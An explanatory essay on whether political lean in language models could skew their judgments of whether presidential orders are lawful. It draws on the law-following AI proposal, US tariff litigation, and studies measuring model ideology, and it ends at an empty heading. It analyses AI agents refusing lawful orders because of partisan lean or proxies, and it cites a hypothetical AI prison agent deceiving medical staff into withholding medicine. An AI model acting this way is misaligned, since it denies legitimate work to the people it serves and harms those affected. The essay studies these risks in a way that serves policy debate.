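# Political and ideological skew in language models' legal judgments

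## When an AI system has to judge whether an official order is lawful

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a computer program that produces text in reply to text after training on a very large amount of human writing. People ask these models legal questions, some of them about the government, such as whether a president may impose a tariff or dismiss an official without the consent of Congress. A legality judgment is a model's answer to whether an official act or order is lawful.

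When a person reads an AI system's legality judgment and decides what to do with it, a wrong judgment is just bad advice. But some legal scholars propose that AI systems in government should decline to carry out orders that break the law, which would mean acting on their own judgments. A model with a political lean, meaning a stable tendency to express positions closer to one political side, might then refuse one party's orders more readily than the other's. Its legality judgments would show a skew, a systematic shift that the law and the facts do not explain.

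### How a language model arrives at a legal answer

Developers give a model legal knowledge through deep learning rather than by writing a list of rules. The model consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. When it makes a mistake on a training example, an algorithm adjusts those strengths slightly to improve the next attempt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, divides development into several stages, two of which most influence a model's answers.

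In pre-training, the model learns to predict how a text continues by processing billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. The resulting base model can plausibly continue almost any document. Its training text presumably includes statutes and court opinions, as well as newspaper columns, campaign speeches and forum arguments about them.

Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers train the model further on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. Sometimes the reward is based on which answers people prefer. For mathematics and computer code, it can come from an automatic check that the answer is correct. Whether a new executive order is lawful can't be checked this way before a court has ruled on it. How a model judges such an order therefore probably depends a good deal on the example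 answers and ratings used in training, and so on the people and other models that produced them.

When someone asks a language model whether an order is lawful, the model generates a reply piece by piece from the question and any instructions that the developer or employer has placed before it. A reasoning system first writes out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, in which it might name the relevant statute and compare earlier cases. With a search tool, it can also fetch the current text of the law. It does not look the verdict up in a fixed table of lawful and unlawful acts. Any sense it has of which arguments are strong comes from the same training that enables it to summarise a precedent. Outsiders can seldom trace where that sense came from because most leading developers disclose little about their data and methods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models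 sometimes give inconsistent answers to identical or similar questions. A single verdict is therefore weak evidence of a settled tendency.

An AI agent is a model with tools and memory that let it pursue a goal with little supervision. It can file a form or send an instruction, or decline to do so.

### How American courts settle the question

A president directs the executive branch largely through written directives, the best known being the executive order. According to *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), an introduction from the Congressional Research Service, such an order has legal effect only if it rests on a power the president already holds. That power must come from Article II of the Constitution, which creates the presidency, or from Congress, usually through a statute.

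Government lawyers are the first to check whether a presidential order is lawful. Under a procedure President Kennedy set in 1962, a draft order goes through the budget office to the attorney general, whose Office of Legal Counsel reviews its form and legality. But the president can sign an order over the lawyers' objections, and presidents have issued some significant orders without this review.

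A court reviews a presidential order only if someone with a stake in it sues. The Supreme Court has held that the main statute for challenging federal agencies does not cover the president's own actions, so plaintiffs usually sue the officials who carry out the order. A case usually begins before a single federal district judge, who can block enforcement. The losing side can go to a court of appeals and then ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

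Judges still turn to a concurring opinion from 1952 when they ask whether the president had the power to act at all. During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize the country's steel mills because of a strike. Congress had not authorised the seizure, and the Supreme Court struck the order down by 6–3. Justice Robert Jackson's concurrence sorted presidential acts by their relation to the will of Congress. In his view, the president's power is greatest where Congress has expressly or implicitly approved the act, and weakest where the act goes against its will. He called the area in between a "zone of twilight" and offered no specific test for it.

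Jackson's scheme leaves judges considerable discretion. In 1981 the Court upheld orders by Presidents Carter and Reagan that suspended lawsuits against Iranian assets. No statute explicitly allowed the suspension, but the justices inferred Congress's approval from the general tenor of its past legislation. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Judicial Review of Executive Orders*, the Court has never set a uniform standard for how closely judges must scrutinise an executive order, and it has been reluctant to strike orders down often.

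The Iranian cases depended partly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which was also at issue in the tariff litigation of 2025 and 2026. President Trump had relied on it to impose tariffs of at least 10 per cent, with much higher rates for dozens of countries. In April 2025, according to the National Agricultural Law Center's *Supreme Court Vacates IEEPA Tariffs*, five businesses sued in the Court of International Trade, a specialised trial court. That court ruled against the tariffs on 28 May, and the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in such cases, upheld the ruling on 29 August, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *Supreme Court Strikes Down IEEPA Tariffs* (2026). The government argued that a statutory power to "regulate…importation" covered tariffs. In February 2026 the Supreme Court rejected that reading, 6–3, in an opinion by Chief Justice Roberts. The justices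 also vacated a judgment that other plaintiffs had won in the federal district court in Washington, because that court had no jurisdiction over the dispute, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*.

For about ten months, there was no final ruling on whether the tariffs were lawful. Three lower courts had ruled against the government, and three justices would eventually disagree with the majority, but the Federal Circuit left the tariffs in place during the appeal. In October 2025, a careful lawyer might well have told a customs official that the tariffs were probably unlawful but that the official should keep collecting them. An AI system in the official's job would also have had to treat the tariffs' lawfulness and whether to keep collecting them as separate questions.

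### The proposal for law-following AI

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that designers should build AI agents to be loyal to the people they work for only within the law. A law-following AI would refuse illegal orders and would not use illegal means to achieve a lawful end. They call the opposite design an AI henchman, an agent that treats the law purely as a set of risks to the people it works for and breaks it when the benefits outweigh those risks.

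They do not ask an agent to obey every law perfectly. They give priority to constitutional law, criminal law and basic tort law, and think an agent should sometimes be free to take an action that may turn out to be illegal. They leave open how sure the agent must be that an action is illegal before it refuses.

The case O'Keefe and colleagues make in *Law-Following AI* is strongest for government, and it rests on what restrains officials now. Human officials may fear prison or the loss of their reputations, but an AI agent does not. Suits for damages are already a weak restraint because various immunities protect the state and its employees. In the paper's example, a prison warden punishes a disrespectful prisoner by having his medicine withheld, which permanently damages his eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden under a federal civil-rights statute, but that statute applies to persons.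 If an AI agent runs the prison and deceives the medical staff into withholding the medicine, and the state is immune from suit, the prisoner may have nobody left to sue.

They also point to a less formal safeguard, which is that a leader who wants to seize power illegally needs soldiers, police and civil servants to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. Replacing them with obedient machines would remove that safeguard. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, add more everyday abuses, such as a tax agency's AI picking the president's opponents for audit or government agents hacking into citizens' devices without legal authority. They propose that Congress make funding conditional on agencies showing, by a specified test, that such agents follow the law before deploying them. They would insist on this for surveillance, prosecution, incarceration and similar coercive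 work, but take no strong position on private users.

All of this requires the system to judge legality for itself. Earlier scholars mostly imagined programmers translating a few laws into code in advance. O'Keefe and colleagues think language models have made that unnecessary, because the models can work with laws in ordinary language. The system could consult human lawyers in hard cases, but having to consult them on every legal question would remove much of the reason for using it. It also could not simply accept its employer's assurance that an order is lawful, because it would then be no check on that employer.

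An agent could judge whether an order is lawful by reasoning from the legal materials to its own conclusion. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that this could lead to radically unorthodox conclusions, which would threaten the stability of the legal order if the agent acted on them. The agent could instead predict what a court would decide, which ties it to an institution with recognised authority. But many rules that bind the executive branch are unlikely to come before a court, and for those there is little to predict. Law-following agents also raise a constitutional problem, because the president can issue interpretations of law that bind the executive branch, usually through the attorney general and the Office of Legal Counsel, and an agent might refuse to act on one. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan believe there are good answers to this objection but concede that the argument is not yet airtight.

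AI companies already build ethical constraints of their own choosing into their models, and critics complain that these reflect the predominantly liberal views of the companies' staff. The criticism intensified in early 2024, when Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from 1943, and the federal government has since adopted rules on neutral AI. O'Keefe and colleagues propose the law as a more legitimate constraint because elected legislators make it, it is usually clearer than ethics, and courts can settle disputes about it. This addresses the criticism only if a model can apply the law without relying on the same contested values.

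In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) doubts that an AI system can judge whether an order is lawful. She argues that if designers aim at the letter of the law, a capable system may satisfy the wording but defeat its purpose. If they aim at the spirit, the system must work out the purpose behind each rule, which she says again requires a choice of values. Her second point probably goes too far, because lawyers have conventions for establishing a statute's purpose whether or not they like the statute. Those conventions still leave some discretion, though, and a political lean could influence how a system uses it.

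### What the 2025 workshop added

More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at the University of Cambridge in August 2025. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) summarise the discussions in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* and disclaim any consensus. Few participants disputed that liability would deter the government's AI agents less than its human agents. The trend in models' legal competence was encouraging. GPT-5 scored almost twenty percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on LegalBench, a leading test of legal tasks.

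Even a competent system needs a method of interpretation, and the proceedings leave open which one it should use. A textualist gives a statute the ordinary meaning of its words, while a purposivist reads it in light of what the legislature was trying to achieve. To interpret "regulate…importation", a textualist model would consult dictionaries and the way other statutes use the phrase, while a purposivist model would consider what Congress wanted from an emergency-powers law in 1977. Either method could in principle favour either side, but the two may well give different answers in a given case, so somebody has to choose between them. Human officials choose separately and differently, whereas a designer makes one choice that every copy of the system then applies.

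The workshop also considered refusals that rest on a proxy, a feature that correlates with illegality in the training data. A model might learn, without anyone instructing it to, that men commit more violent crime than women, and then refuse a man's request that it would have granted to a woman. O'Keefe and colleagues raise this example about sex as a problem of discrimination law, but political party could work in the same way. If a model's training text linked one president's name with the word "unlawful" often enough, the name might sway the model's verdict on a new order, whatever the order contained.

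### The worry as an argument

The concern about political skew is easier to examine as four premises.

1. Language models lean politically.
2. The lean enters their legality judgments.
3. There it works against the administrations of one party.
4. The effect is large enough to change what an AI system does.

If all four hold, a government that relied on law-following AI would obstruct one party's presidents more than the other's, without a legal basis for the difference.

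Each premise can be false even if the earlier ones are true. The second fails if a model's political opinions do not affect its legal judgments. A judge may hold firm political opinions and still apply a statute she dislikes, and a model that favours one side on taxation or abortion might likewise read an emergency-powers law much as any lawyer would. The third fails if the lean affects verdicts but does not favour a particular party. A general suspicion of executive power, for instance, would count against whoever held office. The fourth depends on how sure a system must be that an order is illegal before it refuses, and on the orders it receives. A slight shift is unlikely to change the verdict on an order that any competent lawyer would call unlawful, but it may change the verdict on one that lawyers disagree about. Because the argument needs all four premises, someone who gives each a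 70 per cent chance of being true if the earlier ones are true should give the conclusion a chance of about 24 per cent.

The argument applies to a lean in either direction. Critics of AI companies in the United States have mostly complained of a lean to the left, which would disadvantage Republican administrations, but a lean to the right would disadvantage Democratic ones in the same way. In either case, the system could refuse lawful orders from the side it disfavours or carry out unlawful orders from the side it favours. The second error would be harder to catch, because the official who gave the order would have no reason to complain.

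## What it means to judge one party's government more harshly

If an AI system found far more of one president's orders unlawful than another's, his supporters would probably call it biased, and his opponents would reply that he had broken the law more often. Either side could be right. The word "biased" could also mean several different things, because a political lean can work against one party's administrations in at least three ways:

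- An actor effect occurs when the verdict changes because of which party or person performs an act, with everything else the same.
- A policy effect occurs when the verdict changes because the act serves left-wing or right-wing aims.
- A doctrine effect occurs when the verdict changes because the model prefers a legal theory that one political side favours.

A model could show any of these effects without the others. It could also rule against one administration more often without showing any of them, if that administration issued more unlawful orders.

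### The same order under two presidents

In a party swap, a tester shows a model the same order twice, changing only the party of the president who signed it. The order might freeze hiring at every federal agency for ninety days and cite a statute on managing the civil service. If the model calls the freeze lawful when a Democrat signs it but unlawful when a Republican does, it shows an actor effect.

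Judging one party's government more harshly seems unfair. Statutes give powers to the president, whoever holds the office, and nothing in a civil-service statute makes the legality of a hiring freeze depend on the president's party. An official working under a system that judged the parties differently would be subject to two versions of the law.

The best defence of judging an order partly by who signed it is that the signer's identity can be informative. Some legal rules depend on why an official acted, and a president's speeches or earlier conduct can be evidence of a motive that the order's text leaves out. A judge who has caught an administration misstating its reasons in three cases might reasonably be more suspicious in the fourth. But this is a defence of treating individuals differently, and it is much weaker as a defence of treating parties differently. If the speeches matter, the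 tester can include the same speeches in both versions of the case, and the party label should then make no difference. A model that still changes its answer is holding the conduct of other Republicans or other Democrats against this president.

Human judges also seem to show a modest actor effect. In *Supreme Court Justices' Loyalty to the President*, Epstein and Posner (2016) analysed more than 29,000 votes by justices between 1937 and 2014 in cases where the federal government had a stake. The chance of a vote for the government was 66 per cent while the president who had appointed the justice was in office and 61 per cent under any other president. Because presidents and the justices they choose tend to agree on policy, the analysis controlled for the ideological distance between them. The effect was much stronger among justices appointed by Democrats. It also appeared when the appointing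 president was compared only with later presidents of the same party, which suggests loyalty to a person more than to a party.

A gap of five percentage points is small, and the estimate depends on statistical controls because different presidents bring different cases and no justice votes on the same order under two presidents. A tester can make that comparison directly with a model by presenting the same order under different presidents.

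### An immigration order and an environmental order

A model can ignore the president's party and still favour one side. For example, two orders might each declare a national emergency and redirect a billion dollars that Congress had set aside for military housing, one to a border fence and the other to sea walls against rising water. Both cite the same statute, which allows the president to move the money to "construction that the emergency requires". If the model rejects the fence and approves the sea walls only because it leans left on immigration and climate, it shows a policy effect.

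This model would also reject a Democratic president's fence, so a test that swaps the parties would not detect a problem. But Republican presidents order more fences than Democratic ones, so in practice most of its wrongful rejections would affect Republican presidents.

The objection to a policy effect is that Congress wrote one sentence about emergency construction, and its meaning does not depend on the reader's opinion of the project. Justice Neil Gorsuch gave a real example of the same kind in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court's 2026 tariff ruling. President Trump's lawyers had acknowledged that a win would give future presidents the same latitude. Gorsuch wrote that another president might then put tariffs on petrol-driven cars to respond to climate change. Anyone who would allow one set of tariffs and forbid the other needs to find a basis for the distinction in the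 statute.

The best reply is that there sometimes is such a difference, because the law treats some subjects differently. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, dissenting in the tariff case, argued that courts should read statutes on foreign affairs less suspiciously than domestic ones. Gorsuch accepted a narrower version, in which courts may do so where the president has constitutional powers of his own that overlap with those of Congress. Under either view, an order about the border might have a stronger legal basis than an order about sea walls, and a model that treated them differently for this reason would be applying the law.

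Gorsuch also noted that the foreign affairs category is hard to define, asking whether it includes climate change, which has worldwide consequences, or a global pandemic. A lawyer who dislikes a policy can often find a respectable reason to put it in the less favoured category, and a model trained on lawyers' arguments could presumably do the same. A policy effect may therefore be hard to see in any single answer. Real immigration and environmental orders also rest on different statutes and facts, so unequal verdicts on them prove little unless someone has first matched the legal question, as in the invented pair.

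### A theory that falls harder on one side

Suppose a model reads every emergency statute narrowly, whoever invokes it and for whatever purpose. A president from one party issues forty orders under such statutes, and his successor from the other party issues ten. If half of each group fail on a narrow reading, the model rejects twenty orders from the first president and five from the second. One party loses four times as many orders as the other, even though changing the party or the aim behind any order would not change the model's verdict.

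Jeffrey Pojanowski, a law professor at Notre Dame, starts from the appealing idea that a consistent rule is a fair rule in *Symmetry's Domain* (2025), a review of Zachary Price's book *Constitutional Symmetry*. His example is deference, a readiness to accept the government's own view of its powers. Courts that defer strongly make it equally easy for conservative and progressive agencies to get their way, and courts that refuse to defer make it equally hard. On this view, a court would be partisan only if it switched between the two depending on who was in power.

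Pojanowski credits Price with showing that a rule against deference leans conservative even if judges apply it identically to everyone, because deference suits people who want an energetic federal government, and in the United States those have mostly been progressives. Pojanowski adds that the connection is not inevitable, since some conservatives are willing to pursue their policies through a powerful federal government. Trump's tariffs are an example. A judge who reads emergency statutes narrowly would have ruled against both President Biden's attempt to cancel student debt and President Trump's taxes on imports, so a doctrine can come to favor a different party when the parties change their methods.

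Price goes further in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Theoretical Reasons to Favor Symmetry*, where he argues that a judge's principles can be as partisan as the judge's results, because each side in American politics now has a set of constitutional positions that would turn its main goals into law. A judge who adopts the whole set can be consistent and still deliver what one party wants. Price had argued in *Symmetric Constitutionalism* (2019) that courts should prefer doctrines that protect people on both sides when the legal materials leave room to do so.

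The opposing view is that some readings are simply correct. Pojanowski borrows an analogy from Justice Amy Coney Barrett, in which a parent tells a babysitter to show the children a good time. Nobody would take this as permission to fly them to Disney World. If a narrow reading of emergency statutes follows from how people ordinarily use words, a model that adopts it has read the statutes properly, and whoever wrote them is responsible for the political consequences. Price doubts that such inferences are free of values, because Congress might well want agencies to have room to improvise. Pojanowski worries that if every rule of interpretation had to help both parties equally, someone would also have to audit the rules that resolve doubts about criminal statutes in the defendant's favour and doubts about benefits in favour of veterans.

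#### A consistent theory or a double standard

The argument that consistency is fair holds only if the consistency is real, and the tariff case shows how hard that is to establish. The case involved the major questions doctrine, which requires executive officials who claim an extraordinary power to point to clear authority from Congress. The Court had used the doctrine in 2023 to stop Biden's cancellation of about $430 billion in student debt. Reason's *Gorsuch Blasts Thomas, Alito, and Kavanaugh for Favoring Trump's Illegal Tariffs* (2026) pointed out that the six conservative justices split three to three in the tariff case.

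Gorsuch criticised colleagues on both sides. Justices Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson had read a broadly worded emergency provision generously when Biden's education secretary relied on it, but now read similarly broad words narrowly against Trump. Kavanaugh and the two other dissenters, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, had supported the major questions doctrine in earlier cases and now found that the tariffs satisfied it.

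Kagan's group thought that ordinary interpretation was enough, since the words "regulate…importation" do not mention tariffs and no earlier president had used the statute to impose any. According to *Meltdown in the Major Questions Doctrine*, an article in the *California Law Review*, these three had long doubted that the doctrine was legitimate, so they had no reason to rely on it now. The dissenters thought that the statute was clear enough to pass the doctrine's test, and that the test should not apply to foreign affairs in any case. Both explanations are coherent, but each led to the result that the justices' own political side would be expected to prefer. A handful of cases about different statutes cannot show whether legal reasoning or political preference decided the votes.

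Justices Gorsuch and Barrett come closest to the invented model. According to Max Sarinsky's *Tallying the Votes from Learning Resources*, in Notice & Comment, they are the only two justices who have sided against the government in every recent major questions case. That record is good evidence that they don't apply a double standard in these cases, but it doesn't establish whether their theory is right.

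A model that cites the major questions doctrine against one party's presidents but not against the other's has an actor effect, even if each answer is competent doctrinal reasoning. If the model applies one theory consistently, critics can still object to the choice of theory. That objection is strong if a developer picked the theory because of whom it would hurt, and weak if nearly all competent lawyers accept it. Most cases will probably fall in between, where several theories are defensible and training leaves the model with one that nobody chose. O'Keefe and colleagues think law-following AI requires designers to choose the theory deliberately, which would at least make someone answerable for it. Theories of political neutrality differ on what the designer should choose.

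### Unequal findings and unequal conduct

An administration's base rate is the share of its acts that are actually unlawful. Two administrations can have very different base rates, and any competent judge's verdicts will reflect the difference.

Suppose two administrations each issue 200 orders, and 30 per cent of the first administration's orders are unlawful, compared with 15 per cent of the second's. An impartial judge, human or machine, flags 80 per cent of the unlawful orders and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the lawful ones, whoever signed them. The judge flags 62 of the first administration's orders (48 of the 60 unlawful ones and 14 of the 140 lawful ones) and 41 of the second's (24 of 30 and 17 of 170).

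Now suppose that 15 per cent of each administration's orders are unlawful, but the judge is biased. It still catches 80 per cent of the unlawful orders from both, but it wrongly flags about 22 per cent of one party's lawful orders and 10 per cent of the other's. The total share of orders flagged for each party is the same as in the previous example.

| Judge and administration | Unlawful orders flagged | Lawful orders flagged | Total |
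|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial judge, 30% of orders unlawful | 48 of 60 | 14 of 140 | 62 |
| Impartial judge, 15% of orders unlawful | 24 of 30 | 17 of 170 | 41 |
| Biased judge, disfavoured party, 15% unlawful | 24 of 30 | 38 of 170 | 62 |
| Biased judge, favoured party, 15% unlawful | 24 of 30 | 17 of 170 | 41 |

Someone who sees only the numbers 62 and 41 cannot tell which explanation is true. If an administration issues *N* orders, a share *b* of them unlawful, and the judge flags a share *h* of the unlawful orders and a share *f* of the lawful ones, the expected number of flags is *N* × [*b* × *h* + (1 − *b*) × *f*]. All three rates are unknown, and many combinations of them give the same total.

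One of those combinations involves leniency. Suppose 30 per cent of each administration's orders are unlawful, and the judge wrongly flags 10 per cent of the lawful orders from each. If it catches 80 per cent of one party's unlawful orders but only 45 per cent of the other's, it again flags 62 and 41 orders. The judge treats both parties' lawful orders the same, so the whole difference comes from missing more of the second party's unlawful orders.

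Equal totals would not show that the judge is even-handed either. If the first administration had issued twice as many unlawful orders as the second and the judge flagged 62 from each, the second would have good reason to say it was judged more harshly.

A more refined statistic, the share of flags that were mistaken, can also mislead. The impartial judge was mistaken in 14 of 62 flags (23 per cent) for the first administration and 17 of 41 (41 per cent) for the second. The second administration has the worse figure only because it obeyed the law more often, which gave the judge more lawful orders to get wrong. Its lawyers could present that figure in good faith as proof of bias.

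#### Counting injunctions

American politicians already argue about totals of this kind for nationwide injunctions, which are court orders that stop the government from applying a policy to anyone, including people who took no part in the lawsuit. The Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions Under the First Trump Administration and the Biden Administration* (2025) identified 86 cases with such injunctions under the first Trump administration and 28 under Biden. In 2025, critics of the courts used similar counts as evidence of bias. A page from the Senate Republican Leader (2025) quotes Senator John Kennedy's remark that Trump had passed Biden's four-year total of 14 in less than four months. The Daily Signal linked the count to bias in its headline, *Trump Administration Hit by Record Number of Injunctions From Partisan Courts*.

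The Congressional Research Service called the reasons for the drop under Biden unclear and did not draw that inference. His administration may have pursued policies that were less open to this kind of challenge, or courts may have changed their habits. In several recent cases, judges suspended or cancelled an agency's action instead of issuing an injunction, and the count mostly leaves those cases out. The count also depends on the definition used. The Justice Department counted 19 nationwide injunctions under President Obama, while the *Harvard Law Review* counted 12.

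Plaintiffs also choose where to sue. District courts in California issued the most injunctions against Trump's policies, and district courts in Texas issued the most against Biden's. The *Harvard Law Review* found that the judges who issued nationwide injunctions were overwhelmingly appointees of the other party's presidents. Partisan judging could explain this pattern, but so could plaintiffs taking their best cases to judges they expect to be sympathetic. An AI system that reviewed every order would remove this source of confusion, but the base rates would still be unknown.

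#### Why the base rate is itself in dispute

The worked example gives the number of unlawful orders, but in practice somebody has to decide which orders are unlawful. A manifestly unlawful order is easy enough to identify, because any competent lawyer would see that it is illegal. But competent lawyers disagree in good faith about contested orders, and the answer may depend on which theory of interpretation is used.

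Two lawyers may agree about every fact and still disagree about how many of an administration's orders were unlawful. One who reads emergency statutes narrowly might say 30 per cent, and one who reads them broadly might say 15 per cent. The first would attribute the judge's 62 flags to unequal conduct, and the second would attribute them to bias. Statistical tests can separate an actor effect from unequal conduct fairly well, because a party swap holds the order constant and doesn't require a correct answer. Separating a doctrine effect from unequal conduct requires someone to decide first which doctrine is right.

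### The parallel with discrimination law

American discrimination law has two concepts for a similar problem. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a rule that mentions no such characteristic but disadvantages one group more than others. The standard example of disparate impact is *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high-school diploma or passing scores on general tests for its better jobs, and this requirement excluded Black workers far more often than white ones. The Supreme Court held that the company had to show a connection between the requirement and the work, which it could not do.

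An actor effect corresponds to disparate treatment, since the model's answer changes because of who is asking. A doctrine effect looks like disparate impact. Under a rough version of the *Griggs* test, one would ask whether good legal reasons support the theory, and then whether an equally sound theory would fall less heavily on one party.

A policy effect fits neither category neatly. It mentions no party, but it is not a neutral rule either, because the model's preference between fences and sea walls is irrelevant to the legal question. The closest comparison is a refusal based on a proxy such as sex. O'Keefe and colleagues think such a refusal could cause trouble, especially where the law recognises disparate impact, because a plaintiff there need not prove that anyone intended to discriminate.

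The comparison with hiring discrimination helps distinguish the effects, but the two cases differ in several ways. A disparity in hiring is suspicious partly because race and sex have no bearing on whether someone deserves a job. Whether an administration deserves an adverse verdict depends on what it did, and there is no reason to expect two administrations to break the law equally often. A rule that presumed equal conduct would favor the administration that broke the law more often.

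An employer can also defend a test by showing that people who score well on it do the job well, and it can measure job performance separately from the test. A legal theory has no comparable outside measure. Later court rulings come closest, but courts use contested theories too, and many orders never reach a court.

Corrections also differ in whom they harm. Nobody loses much when a company drops a useless diploma requirement, but if a developer relaxes a model's reading of emergency statutes to make the totals look more even, some unlawful orders may go through and harm people regardless of which party they voted for.

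Finally, disparate impact is a partisan subject in the United States, where progressives have mostly defended it and conservatives have often attacked it. A developer who adopted it as the test of a model's political neutrality would be taking a position that one side rejects.

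## The political lean of language models and how it is measured

Most researchers who measure a model's politics use a method from opinion research. They give the model questions that voters or politicians have already answered and see whose answers it matches. The result describes a pattern in the model's output, whether or not a model can have beliefs. But the pattern can change a lot depending on which questions are chosen and who seems to be asking them.

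### Survey questions and votes in Congress

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, compared 43 models with American voters and legislators. For the comparison with voters, they used 46 questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a national survey of 60,000 people. The questions covered subjects such as abortion, climate change, gun control, healthcare and policing. The researchers told each model to pretend to be an American voter and answer "support" or "oppose". A statistical method reduced all the answers to the single scale that best separated the respondents. The average strong Democrat scored about −3 on this scale and the average strong Republican about +4.2.

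Every model scored on the Democratic side of the scale. GPT-4o and GLM 5 Turbo were further left than the average strong Democrat. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, among the most conservative models in the sample, were only slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat. The scale is a crude summary, though, because it accounts for only 32 per cent of the variation in people's answers.

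To test whether the models were only imitating an imagined voter, Aldahoul and colleagues repeated the survey without the instruction to pretend. Agreement with the original answers was about 0.7 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, so the role-play probably didn't create the lean. When they asked the models to answer "as an LLM", several declined to take positions, and the rest mostly gave answers similar to their earlier ones. For some models, then, the lean appears only when they are pressed for an opinion.

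Models' lean also varies widely by issue, which the overall score does not show. Across all pairs of model and issue, about half of the positions were to the left of the average strong Democrat, and only about 3 per cent were to the right of the average strong Republican. Models were furthest left on healthcare, government spending, climate and welfare. On gun control, immigration and taxes, most fell between the two partisan averages. Mistral Large was liberal on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on policing. If this kind of lean carried over into legality judgments, the policy effect should be larger for an order about climate than for one about the border.

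The congressional experiment used 1,221 floor votes held since 2007. Each model played a member of the House of Representatives and voted on bills based on their descriptions. Aldahoul and colleagues then placed the models and 1,327 real legislators on a common map, where those who vote alike are close together. On the main left-right dimension, the models were spread across nearly the whole gap between the parties, a much more moderate result than the survey's. The paper also describes the models as more liberal than most Democrats on a second dimension, related to civil rights, but it is inconsistent about which end of that dimension is liberal, so this finding deserves less weight.

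Some models ranked very differently in the two experiments. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most liberal on the survey but among the most conservative on the bills, and Phi 3.5 MoE was the reverse. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, cites a Swiss study by Barmettler that points to a similar gap between opinions and votes. Most models in that study leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real referendums.

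A bill resembles an executive order more than a survey question does, because it is a specific measure with details and costs. The moderate placement is therefore probably the better first guess about how a model would treat an order. It is still only a guess, since a vote on a bill expresses what the voter wants and a legality judgment is supposed to ignore that. (The same paper's comparison with Supreme Court justices comes closer to legal work.)

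### Where in training the lean arises

Developers can change a lean more easily if it comes from post-training than if it comes from pre-training. To find out which stage matters more, Aldahoul and colleagues gave the survey to both the base model and the finished assistant for Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They ran each version ten times and reversed the order of the two answers in half of the runs.

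On the 2022 questions, the Falcon and Qwen base models scored near the political centre. After post-training, the Falcon, Qwen and Llama assistants all scored about −2.75, close to the average strong Democrat. Post-training moved Qwen 3.4 points to the left and Falcon 2.9. Llama moved only 1.0 point because its base model already scored −1.73, between the average weak and strong Democrat. On the 2024 questions, post-training also moved all three model families to the left.

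Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that post-training introduces the lean or greatly amplifies it. I accept that it amplifies the lean in these three model families, but I am less sure that it introduces it.

A base model that answers "support" to both liberal and conservative proposals will score near the centre without being moderate in any useful sense. The base models did give a near-even mix of liberal and conservative answers. A fourth family, Mistral Nemo, was excluded because its base model chose whichever answer came first.

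There is also some evidence of a lean in the training data. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) reports that Ceron and colleagues classified the political content of English training data in 2025 and found that most of it leaned left, in both pre-training and post-training data. Post-training may bring out a tendency that the base model's survey answers were too erratic to reveal. Results from three open-weight model families, one of which shifted much less than the others, can't establish what happens at companies that publish no base models.

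### Parliaments and parties outside the United States

A model that is to the left of American voters might be close to the centre in another country. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, had models vote on 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish motions. They showed the models only the part of each motion that proposes an action, because the preamble often contains persuasive language. They then used the real parties' votes and experts' ratings of those parties to estimate the models' political positions.

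The models clustered around the centre-left in all three countries, well away from the right-wing conservative parties. The match was loose in places, such as the Netherlands, where the models resembled the progressive parties on economics but were closer to moderate or mildly traditional parties on social questions. Chen and colleagues also report a bias against right-conservative parties in tests of how party names affect the models' answers.

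Their models are old and mostly small, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, so the benchmark is better evidence that the pattern holds across countries than that it persists in current models. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, a study of the Swedish election of September 2026. They asked six models for essays, speeches, social media posts and other texts on 107 political proposals, for a total of 148,302 attempts. Another model rated how far each text supported or opposed the proposal, from +2 to −2. For 97 of the proposals, the researchers could compare the average rating with the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties.

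All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, a centre-left party, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) described all the models except Grok as near the middle of Swedish politics. Grok was about equally close to the Social Democrats and the Moderates, the main centre-right party. It differed most from the other models on migration, crime and gender. Grok's texts averaged +1.22 on whether health and education staff should have to report undocumented migrants, compared with −0.03 for the other five models.

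A model can appear to be in the middle because it writes neutral text. The researchers coded every party as agreeing or disagreeing with each proposal, at 1 or 2 points from zero, so a model that always wrote balanced text would be 1 to 2 points from every party. The models' distances ranged from 1.45 to 1.92. GPT wrote mostly neutral text on 77 of the 107 proposals, and it looks central largely because it avoided taking sides. The ratings also came from a single model, and the planned check by human coders was unfinished.

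Bruinsma and colleagues adapted the method of their Swedish study from an American one, *IssueBench* (Röttger and colleagues, 2026), which found that all ten models tested were closer to Democratic than to Republican voters on a subset of issues. They suggest that their own more balanced result reflects Sweden's more left-leaning politics. The American scale is the relevant one for a dispute about American presidents, and a model near the Swedish centre could still be some way to the left on it.

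### Grok and the newest models

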